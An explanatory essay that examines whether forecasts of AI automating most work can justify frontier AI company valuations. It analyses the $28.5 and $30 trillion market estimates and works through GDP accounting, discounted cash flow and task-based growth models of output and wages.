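# Forecasts that AI Could Take Over Most of the Economy, and Whether They Can Support a Valuation

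## What do these forecasts claim, and what does a valuation need to know?

Several AI companies, investors and researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could come to do most of the work that employers now pay people to do. Many of them also argue that investors should measure the companies that sell AI against the whole economy, because the software market is too small a yardstick. This second claim mostly concerns frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the spring of 2026, new funding valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) asks what the two would have to earn to be worth that much.

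The start-up Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI. *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the company's goal as "the full automation of the economy" and measures the opportunity by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The venture capital firm Sequoia makes a softer case in *The Cognitive Revolution*. It predicts that machines will do 99.9% of cognitive work, and values such work at roughly half of a $120 trillion world economy. But the 99.9% refers to the quantity of thinking, and Sequoia expects people to keep their place in the economy while machines compute vastly more. It cites American farming as a precedent, since farming's share of employment fell from over 75% in 1800 to about 1% today without leaving three quarters of the country out of work.

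Companies also express the idea as a total addressable market (TAM), the yearly revenue a company would earn if it won every customer in the market it defines. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate*, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its own TAM exceeds $30 trillion. A TAM is a ceiling and carries no date. Economic scenarios are another thing again: Anthropic has published a set of them running to 2030, which it calls "not predictions" and to which it attaches no probabilities. An investor who wants to get from any of these statements to the price of a share has to accept four further claims:

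1. AI can do the task, well enough and reliably enough that someone would pay for the result.
2. Firms adopt it and reorganise their work around it.
3. The economy's total output rises.
4. AI companies keep part of the gain as profit.

### How the claims come apart

AI can be capable of doing a job for years before many firms use it to do so. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tracked "deep adoption", in which a company uses AI to carry out tasks inside its business processes. Among the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index, deep adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025, and the technology sector accounted for two thirds of the 2025 figure. AI has improved considerably since then, so that figure is probably out of date. The gap between trying a tool and rebuilding a company around it may last longer, and *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) treats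 it as a structural divide that standard valuation practice does not yet account for.

Adoption need not raise output either. The S&P 500 study found no significant association between AI adoption and revenue per employee. This is weak evidence against an effect, since few firms had adopted AI deeply and the study reports only correlations. Technology firms that had adopted AI more deeply had a higher Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Investors were already paying more for these firms, even though the study had not found higher productivity across the sample.

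In theory, too, AI could do a great many tasks and still raise output only moderately. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) sets out scenarios in which some essential tasks still need people, and the scarcity of those people limits everything else. A law firm whose AI drafts contracts in seconds can still close only as many deals as its partners have time to check. In one scenario, AI raises output a great deal during a transition, until the same shortage stops the rise. Growth accelerates permanently only when production no longer needs scarce human thinking. Economists reserve the term "transformative AI" for systems with roughly that reach, which can do nearly all economically valuable work and so fundamentally change growth, wages and ownership.

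Even if output rises, the sellers of the technology may keep little of the benefit. Economists call the part a seller keeps "value capture". Peterson draws on work by economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that the profits from an invention often go to whoever controls the things needed to bring it to market, such as factories or distribution networks. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan that Anthropic could lose much of its potential market if companies turn to industry-specific models built on cheaper open-source systems.

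### Output, value added and the wage bill

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what an economy produces in a year. It is smaller than the sum of all companies' sales, because companies sell to one another. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures, explains the difference with the example of a kayak maker. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the firm sells $200,000 worth of kayaks in a year and spends $120,000 on fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy. Its value added is the difference, $80,000, which covers $50,000 in pay for its one employee, $5,000 in local taxes and $25,000 in profit. GDP is the sum of value added over all industries. Adding up sales instead would count the fibreglass twice, once when its maker sold it and again in the price of the kayak.

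Double counting makes total sales much larger than GDP. In the third quarter of 2021, total sales on this basis, which statisticians call gross output, came to $41.8 trillion in the United States, while GDP was $23.2 trillion, according to the explainer *What is Gross Output?*. A company's revenue is comparable to gross output rather than GDP. An AI company with $1 trillion in sales that paid $500 billion of it to chip makers and cloud providers would contribute $500 billion to GDP. Its sales would equal about 3% of the American GDP of $32.5 trillion that Nolan reports, but its contribution would be about 1.5%. Revenue also depends on bookkeeping, because an AI company that sells through a cloud provider can record the customer's full payment or only the part it receives. Peterson notes that firms reportedly differ on this.

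The total wages for jobs AI could do are an even looser guide to AI companies' revenue, and on their own they can't be used to predict growth. If a company replaces a bookkeeper paid $100,000 a year with an AI service costing $20,000 (the numbers are again made up), the AI company's revenue is $20,000. If the AI company spends $12,000 of that on computing, its value added is $8,000, and it must still pay its own staff before it makes any profit. The bookkeeper's former employer keeps the other $80,000, or passes it on to customers if competition forces prices down. The replacement itself doesn't change GDP, because the same bookkeeping gets done. GDP rises when the bookkeeper finds other productive work, or when her former employer uses the savings to produce more.

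This example changes who gets the income. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines the labour share, in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, as the percentage of economic output that goes to workers as compensation. It has been falling for decades. In American private business outside farming, labour fell from 67.8% of the cost of production in 1987 to 58.3% in 2024, according to BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series. AI companies and their customers could in principle profit by pushing the labour share lower still, with no growth in output. The asset manager PIMCO calculates in *The Economics of AI Scale* that if savings on labour were AI's only benefit, market valuations would require $1.2 trillion a year to move from workers to owners of capital, a fall of 4 percentage points in labour's share of national income. Labour lost about 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when American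 manufacturing was moving abroad. PIMCO concludes that investors must also be counting on new ideas and products, and therefore on growth.

To tell whether a technology is making an economy more productive, economists look at total factor productivity, or TFP: the output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The usual calculation weights the growth of each input by its share of costs and subtracts it from the growth of output:

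TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth)

If output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the capital stock by 3%, a labour share of 58.3% gives TFP growth of about 1.2%. Data centres count as capital, so a country can grow quickly while building them and show little TFP growth. An AI that did people's work at exactly the cost of their wages would leave TFP unchanged.

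### What a share price has to add up

A company is worth the cash that its owners can eventually take out of it. The relevant figure is free cash flow, the cash left from revenue after operating costs, taxes and investment. Cash that arrives later is worth less, because an investor could have put the money to use in the meantime and because the company may never deliver it. The discounted cash flow method deals with both by shrinking each future year's cash at a yearly rate, the discount rate, which stands for the return that investors require. Damodaran, in *Getting Closure in Valuation*, a set of slides from New York University's business school, gives the standard form, which can be written out as:

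Value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + TV/(1 + r)ⁿ

CF is the free cash flow expected in each year, r is the discount rate, n is the last year the analyst forecasts separately, and TV is the terminal value, which covers all cash flows after year n.

Take a single payment of $100 in ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, the analyst divides by 1.1 ten times over, which is the same as dividing by 2.59, and gets about $39. At 15% the divisor is 4.05 and the payment is worth about $25 today. Waiting longer costs more:

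| $100 received in | Value today at 10% | Value today at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $62 | $50 |
| 10 years | $39 | $25 |
| 15 years | $24 | $12 |
| 20 years | $15 | $6 |

At a 15% discount rate, the rate in Peterson's main calculation, each five-year delay halves the value. An investor who correctly expects AI to transform the economy, but expects it a decade too early, would pay four times what the investment is worth.

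Analysts cannot forecast every year forever, so they stop at some point, often after ten years, and assume that cash flow grows at a constant rate g from then on. The terminal value is the next year's cash flow divided by r − g, where r is the discount rate. If that cash flow is $100 and g is 2%, the terminal value is $1,250 at a discount rate of 10% and $769 at 15%. Discounted from year ten to today, these become $482 and $190, so raising the discount rate by five points removes about 60% of the value. As g approaches r, the terminal value grows without limit. Damodaran's *Terminal Value* caps g at the growth rate of the economy in which the company operates, because a company that grew faster forever would become larger than the economy itself. Damodaran uses the interest rate on safe government bonds as a proxy for the cap, reasoning that it tracks the economy's growth over long periods.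 By that logic, an analyst who raises g because they expect AI to speed up growth permanently should raise the discount rate too.

Most of a company's value usually sits in this last term. In Damodaran's valuation of Disney from November 2013, the company's operations were worth $125 billion, and more than 70% of that came from after year ten. Peterson puts the share at about three quarters for both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Disney already had $3.2 billion a year in free cash flow, which Damodaran projected would reach $8.9 billion, while Peterson's calculation starts with both AI companies losing ten cents of cash on every dollar of sales. Peterson also does a reverse valuation, which starts with the price and solves for the revenue that would justify it.

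Growth in the terminal years also has to be paid for, because a company grows by reinvesting. Its growth rate equals the share of profit it reinvests times the return on that investment. Suppose a firm makes $100 million a year after tax, faces a discount rate of 10% and grows at 3%. If new investment returns 20%, the firm reinvests 15% of its profit and its terminal value is $1,214 million. If new investment returns 10%, it reinvests 30% and its terminal value is $1,000 million, the same as if it never grew. A frontier AI company that must keep training new models just to keep its customers could therefore grow enormously without adding value for its shareholders. Terminal value depends more on how much value the company captures, and for how many years, than on how large the market becomes.

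The cash flows in the formula are expected values, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A single assumed growth rate can hide those likelihoods in what *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* calls "one opaque number", so readers can't tell whether the analyst doubted the technology, the customers or the company. Stating each claim separately shows where the doubts are. A forecast that AI will take over most of the economy supports a valuation only if AI can do the work, firms adopt it, output grows and AI companies keep part of the gain. This must also happen soon enough for the profits to still be worth much after discounting, and the profits must go to the company being valued rather than a rival.

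## How do AI companies arrive at markets of $30 trillion?

Before a company first sells shares to the American public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement called Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the form is the prospectus, the document investors read before they buy. It often includes an estimate of the company's total addressable market, and the SEC does not check whether the estimate is sensible. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements, but it is hard to prove that an estimate of a market's maximum size was false if the estimate gives no date.

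### SpaceX and its $28.5 trillion

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, also owns the AI developer xAI. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) gave the company's market estimate in April, a month before SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May. The company wrote that it had identified "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", and put it at $28.5 trillion. Fortune (2026) lists the parts:

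| Part of the market | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Space | 370 |
| Starlink satellite broadband | 870 |
| Starlink mobile | 740 |
| AI infrastructure | 2,400 |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | 760 |
| Digital advertising | 600 |
| Enterprise applications of AI | 22,700 |

AI accounts for 93% of SpaceX's total market estimate, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The company's space business accounts for a little over 1%. Enterprise applications, meaning AI that companies use in their own work, make up about 80% of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on how SpaceX calculated that figure.

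Existing software budgets are too small to account for a market of $30 trillion. Yearly spending on enterprise software outside China is almost $1.5 trillion, according to Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst quoted in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). SpaceX's figure for AI applications is $22.7 trillion, about fifteen times as much, even though it leaves out Russia as well as China. To spend that much, businesses would have to redirect money that they now spend on other things, and the largest expense that AI could plausibly replace is pay.

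The parts also overlap. A company that sells AI applications pays for data centres out of what its customers pay. Anthropic, for instance, rents computing from SpaceX, and Fried reports that these payments could reach $3.1 billion a month, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX won every business customer for AI applications, Anthropic would have far less reason to rent SpaceX's computers. SpaceX could therefore never collect the full amount for both applications and infrastructure, to the extent that the infrastructure figure counts sales to rival AI companies. This is the same double counting as with the kayak maker's fibreglass. The correction would be small, because infrastructure is only about 8% of the total.

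### Anthropic and its $30 trillion

In August 2026 Corrie Driebusch of the *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic would probably tell investors that its potential revenue was more than $30 trillion a year. The report is second-hand evidence of what the company planned to tell investors, and was published before Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October.

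According to the same people, Anthropic looked at all the work that AI models could complete, rather than starting from what customers already spend on software (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). The cover of the S-1 puts Anthropic under industry code 7372, which the SEC uses for packaged software, but no software company has ever had a market this large.

The estimate would help Anthropic sell shares. The company was reportedly considering an offering of up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market*. SpaceX reportedly sold $86 billion of shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Other companies have also claimed large markets before their offerings, including Uber, which claimed $6 trillion in 2019, and WeWork, which claimed $3 trillion before an offering that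 it abandoned.

### Adding up the payroll

Anyone can make this kind of estimate from public employment statistics. For each occupation that AI might be able to do, the analyst decides what share of the work AI could perform and multiplies it by the number of workers and their average pay. The estimated market is the sum across occupations.

Take an invented country with a million bookkeepers on $50,000 a year, half a million software developers on $120,000 and two million nurses on $80,000. Their combined pay is $270 billion. Two analysts with the same statistics could reach very different markets:

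| Occupation | Total pay ($bn) | Optimist: share AI could do | Market ($bn) | Sceptic: share AI could do | Market ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 50 | 100% | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Software developers | 60 | 100% | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Nurses | 160 | 25% | 40 | 10% | 16 |
| **All three** | **270** | | **150** | | **76** |

A statistical office can check the pay figures, but the shares are forecasts about technology. The optimist's estimate of the market is about twice the sceptic's, entirely because their forecasts differ. Neither analyst has had to say when AI will be able to do the work or how much an AI company could charge for it. The calculation uses the worker's full pay as the price.

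The choice of countries matters as much. Mechanize puts American wages at about $18 trillion a year. Even if AI could do every American job and employers paid AI companies the full wage, the market would be about $12 trillion short of Anthropic's $30 trillion. An estimate that reaches $30 trillion from wages alone must therefore include workers abroad. Mechanize puts wages worldwide at $60 trillion, so $30 trillion would be half of all wages.

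Half of the world's wages is a large share, because the total includes the pay of builders, cooks, farm workers and drivers, whose work a language model cannot do without a machine to move things. An analyst could reach half by including work done by robots, or by adding amounts other than wages, such as the profits of self-employed professionals or what companies pay to outsourcing firms. The totals are also imprecise. Sequoia's estimate for cognitive work alone, roughly $60 trillion, is as large as Mechanize's total for all the wages in the world, so the two must define work differently.

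### How large $30 trillion is

The table compares the two estimates with amounts that people have actually spent or earned. These amounts include Anthropic's run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion from the company's amended filing. The run rate is four times that, or $68 billion.

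| Yearly amount | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, third quarter of 2026 | 0.07 |
| Anthropic's reported sales ambition for the end of the decade | 0.2 |
| Enterprise software spending outside China | 1.5 |
| Revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 | 2.4 |
| Wages, United States | 18 |
| SpaceX's market estimate | 28.5 |
| Anthropic's reported market estimate | more than 30 |
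| GDP, United States | 32.5 |
| Wages, world | 60 |
| GDP, world | 120 |

Fred Hickey, who edits the investment newsletter *The High-Tech Strategist*, called the $30 trillion claim absurd because it almost equals American GDP. That is slightly unfair, because Anthropic also sells abroad. The world economy is a better comparison, and $30 trillion is a quarter of it. GDP is also not a strict limit on sales, because companies' total sales are larger than the value they add. Even so, a quarter of world GDP would be an extraordinary amount for customers to pay to one kind of supplier. SpaceX's $28.5 trillion figure leaves out China and Russia, which produce roughly a fifth of the world's output, so it is close to 30% of GDP in the countries SpaceX counts.

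The comparison with technology companies is harder to explain away. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had $2.4 trillion in revenue last year, according to FactSet data that the *Journal* cited. Anthropic's reported market is more than twelve times that. If the count follows S&P's sector labels, it leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so the ratio for everything people call "tech" would be lower. The market would still be several times the revenue of the industry that has produced most of the stock market's biggest companies.

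The two companies' market estimates also can't be added together. SpaceX and Anthropic both count the work that businesses now pay people to do, and a business that uses one company's AI for its accounting doesn't need the other's for that work. Adding the AI part of SpaceX's estimate to Anthropic's gives about $56 trillion, nearly half of world GDP. OpenAI and Google could estimate their markets the same way and get similar figures.

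Alex Brunicki of Backed VC told Nolan that professional investors will probably treat the estimate in the prospectus as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts of cash flow, starting from Anthropic's current markets, contracts and planned products. Individual investors are more likely to take it at face value. The professionals would pay more attention to nearer targets, such as the yearly sales of almost $200 billion that Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach by 2030, which would be about two thirds of 1% of $30 trillion.

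### From what AI can do to what a company can earn

AI developers described their goal in terms of paid work long before they described it as a market. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns what the systems can do, so a system could meet it without earning its owner any money.

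Company leaders have since made similar forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Musk told a conference in Paris in 2024 that, if things went well, probably nobody would have a job, because AI and robots would provide whatever goods and services people wanted. Both forecasts are about workers and leave open who would be paid for the machines' work.

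Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero once sufficiently powerful AI joined the workforce. If he is right, customers will benefit enormously, but estimates of the market based on today's wages will be far too high, because nobody will pay today's wages for work that costs almost nothing.

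Mechanize combined the two kinds of claim when it measured its opportunity by the world's wages, and Anthropic reportedly did much the same in its own estimate. According to Echo Wang's Reuters report on the draft prospectus, Anthropic is betting that AI will change the world economy more deeply than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did.

The technology writer Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that this is still not enough for investors. He thinks the offering makes sense only if Anthropic itself wins a race to superintelligence, because a transformation shared among OpenAI, Google, Meta and others would not justify the price. He is right that a claim about AI in general does not establish anything about one company, but he overstates how much of the market Anthropic needs. Several companies could each take $200 billion a year out of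 $30 trillion, and Vested Finance points out that Anthropic's own revenue plan is far below $30 trillion. Whether $200 billion a year would support a $2 trillion valuation depends on profit and timing.

Even so, the S-1 partly supports Gruber. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI takes over the work of improving AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this is not counting on a comfortable share of a very large market.

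### Is a wage bill a market?

The people who defend these estimates argue that earlier software could help with a job but not finish it. A spreadsheet made an accountant faster, but the firm still needed the accountant, so the seller could charge only for a tool. Anthropic and its competitors argue that their models increasingly finish the job, from drafting a legal document to writing and reviewing code. Brunicki told Nolan that if Claude, Anthropic's model, replaces the work from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

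This argument holds even if AI does only part of each job. Suppose a firm pays an accountant $90,000 a year and spends $600 a year on accounting software. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, does a tenth of the accountant's work for half of what the firm pays the accountant to do it. The firm would pay the AI company $4,500 a year, more than seven times its software bill, and still save money. An analyst who looked only at software budgets would miss nearly all of this revenue.

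The wage-bill estimate depends on spending that mostly has not happened yet. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are sizeable customers of Anthropic, and Fried reports that those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026. Bajarin takes this kind of figure as a sign that the industry is at an early stage. But spending could also be this low because customers have found a few good uses for AI and are having trouble finding more, and a single quarter's figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

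The more basic objection is that the wage bill is the most AI companies could charge for today's work, and competition between them could push the price far lower. An employer who pays someone $100,000 to do a job has no reason to pay more for a machine to do it equally well, and will usually want a discount for the trouble of switching and the risk of mistakes. In the earlier example, the employer replaced a bookkeeper with a $20,000 service, so AI companies would collect a fifth of the amount that the market estimate counts.

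A defender can answer that people buy more work when it's cheaper. Small shops that could never afford a bookkeeper might buy one at $20,000, and a household that can't pay for a lawyer might pay for an AI that drafts its letters. In principle, this could make the market larger than today's wages. But if the price of bookkeeping falls by 80%, customers must buy five times as much of it for total spending to stay the same. That seems possible for some kinds of work, such as software, though it's harder to believe for tax returns, since most people need only one a year.

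The estimate also uses today's wages, which employers pay because only people can do the work. If AI could do half of the world's paid work, wages would change both in the jobs it took over and in the jobs left to people, so the total behind the estimate would no longer be correct.

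## What happens to output and wages if AI can do almost every task?

To work out how wages and prices would change if AI did a large share of the world's work, economists typically treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer, wiring a socket or checking a contract. The result depends on how many of these tasks machines can do, and even more on whether having plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

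### Output as a list of tasks

In this model either people or capital can do a task, and capital includes computers, software, robots and buildings. Firms choose whichever costs less per unit of work. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and processes 40 insurance claims an hour, or 75 cents per claim. If a computer system costs $10 an hour and processes 10 claims an hour, each claim costs $1, so the firm keeps the worker. Once the system can process 14 claims an hour, the cost per claim falls to 71 cents and the firm automates the task. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the switch brings almost no gain, because firms make it when the two costs are about equal. The gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people do.

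To add the tasks up into total output, most of this literature uses the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, X₁ is the amount of the first task done, X₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1 and reflect how much each task matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%.

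If the price of drafting contracts halves relative to negotiating them, the effect on drafting's share of clients' bills depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks. If σ is 0.5, clients buy about 1.4 times as much drafting relative to negotiating, so drafting's share falls. If σ is 2, they buy four times as much, and its share rises. If σ is 1, the lower price and higher relative quantity cancel out, and the shares never change, whatever the technology, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains.

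Now suppose that an economy has two groups of tasks with equal shares of spending, and that AI makes one group ten times as productive. The people and machines in each group stay where they are. Start with X₁ = X₂ = 1, both weights at 0.5 and output at 1. AI raises X₁ to 10. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula gives

Y = 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

The automated group's share of income is its term divided by the sum in brackets, 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² ≈ 4.3. The automated group's share of income is then 1.58/2.08, or about 76%.

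| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with the start | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| Automated group's share of income (50% at the start) | 9% | 50% | 76% |
| Automated group's income, compared with the start | 0.33 times | 3.2 times | 6.6 times |
| Other group's income, compared with the start | 3.3 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Output if the automated group became infinitely productive | 2 times | no limit | no limit |

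With the low elasticity, the automated group does ten times as much work as before, but its total income falls to a third of what it was. The other group does the same work as before and collects 91% of all income. An AI that did most of the economy's tasks could therefore earn a small share of the economy's income, and the company that built it would receive only some of that.

The example is a little too harsh, because people would leave the automated group for the other one, where pay is rising. If all inputs could move freely, output with σ at 0.5 would rise to 2.3 times its starting level, and the automated group's share would settle at 24%, still less than half its starting share.

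### Weak links and cost disease

When σ is below 1, economists call the tasks weak links, because a shortage of any one of them holds back total output. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, no matter how good its other parts were. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts the example in a summary of an essay by Charles Jones, coauthor of the Jones and Tonetti paper.

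Jones and Tonetti work out an extreme case. Suppose AI could do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts, and nothing else in the economy changed. If those tasks had received a share s of spending, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and work that people could do remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third. The table applies the formula to both, and to a case where AI does 95% of all work.

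| Work that AI does without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of spending | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of spending | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth, and unlimited supplies of 95% of all work would multiply it by only 3.6. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it holds the rest of the economy fixed. Output would rise more if the accountants and programmers whom AI displaced became nurses and electricians.

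Whether the economy grows modestly or enormously therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured for the tasks AI is about to take over. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. The history of computing also suggests a low number. Aghion, Jones and Jones note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster at arithmetic since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. With an elasticity of 1 or more, progress that fast in a single task would have sped up growth in the whole economy. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

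Machines that only did arithmetic may be a poor guide to machines that can also decide what to calculate. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. Another dispute is over whether the list of tasks should be fixed. Jones and Tonetti keep it fixed because, with σ below 1, a new task is one more thing that can hold production back, which would be a poor way to model an invention. They instead treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor is a new way of tilling soil. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes the fixed list and expects automation to arrive sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

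Weak links also explain what economists call cost disease, a pattern William Baumol described in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and later manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of GDP. Their products become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them, even while consuming more. Spending moves to services whose productivity hardly improves. Rising incomes can add to the effect, since richer households spend a larger share of their budget on health care but don't buy many more fridges.

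Cost disease limits measured growth more than it limits living standards, as Coey (2025) argues. If AI made legal advice, tutoring and medical diagnosis almost free, people would be far better off, even if they spent their money on things AI couldn't provide and that kept GDP growth slow. AI companies would receive little of that benefit as revenue.

### Wages when few tasks are left

Workers can keep a large share of income even when machines do nearly everything, because production still depends on the tasks that only people can do. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year, so that automation approaches 100% without reaching it. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to the owners of capital. But as capital accumulates, machine-made goods get cheaper and spending shifts to the tasks that only people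 can do, which raises labour's share. In the simulation these two effects balance, and workers end up with about two thirds of income while doing a share of tasks that shrinks toward zero.

The balance needs an elasticity below 1, a supply of human tasks that never runs out, and automation that is slow relative to saving. If machines take over tasks too quickly, the economy can't build capital fast enough to make labour scarce, and labour's share can fall to zero. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also assumes a low elasticity but reaches a worse result for workers. In its model, data from production makes machines better at more tasks, and automation can spread fast enough to outweigh cost disease, so capital's share rises.

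*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies what happens if human tasks run out. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more of them over time. In their model, a worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as labour is scarcer in the tasks left to people than capital is in the automated ones. Once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the stock of capital and L is labour, the two earn the same, because either can do the next task.

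Wages can drop suddenly, with no warning in their earlier trend. In one example, Korinek and Suh give the economy ten units of capital for each unit of labour and set σ at 0.2. Wages climb faster and faster until machines do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall sharply at around 83%, and have lost about 85% of their value by the time machines can do ten elevenths (about 91%) of tasks. By then output has risen elevenfold, and ten elevenths of it goes to the owners of capital.

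Saving has the opposite effect, since more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for how automation and capital accumulation interact, all with σ at 0.5.

| Scenario | Which tasks machines take over | Growth of output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | About 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
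| Full automation in 20 years | All | Reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | All | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Rises early, then continues more slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 18% growth rate comes almost directly from the numbers that Korinek and Suh chose. Once machines can do every task, output is proportional to capital, and Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Growth is that 50%, minus 10% for wear and 4% for people's preference for spending now, all divided by 2 for their reluctance to let consumption rise steeply over time. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units instead, growth would be 8%. The wage collapse doesn't depend on this figure, because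 it happens whenever machines can do every task, however much people save. In the simulation, wages end up at a little over a third of where they started. Society could prevent the collapse by keeping some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, even when a machine could do them.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about labour's share. Restrepo, a Yale economist, discloses in the chapter that he has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy must expand to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it can do without. Energy and food production are bottlenecks, while live performances and hospitality might be supplementary. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the world's computing capacity grows without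 limit.

If AI can do almost every task, firms automate every bottleneck. A worker's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace them, since an employer would otherwise use the computing. Computing keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't, so labour's share of income falls toward zero even if wages hold up. This holds whatever the initial elasticity of substitution between tasks, because people and computers become interchangeable in all the work that growth needs. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but only because the pay is too low to make using computers worthwhile.

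Restrepo's figures give an idea of how long this could take. He puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21, or a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. Eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27 operations per second. If replacing a worker took a brain's worth of computing, capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match humanity's, and only then would labour's share have to drop to half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the growth would take roughly ten to thirteen years, or much less if AI needs less computing than a brain to do the same job.

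Restrepo also argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, workers lose about two thirds of their pay. The results differ because Korinek and Suh's workers use capital from the beginning, and full automation more than triples its rental price. Workers who tried to carry on as before would have to outbid the AI economy for that capital. Restrepo's workers start with no computing, and their zone needs nothing that the AI economy also needs. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

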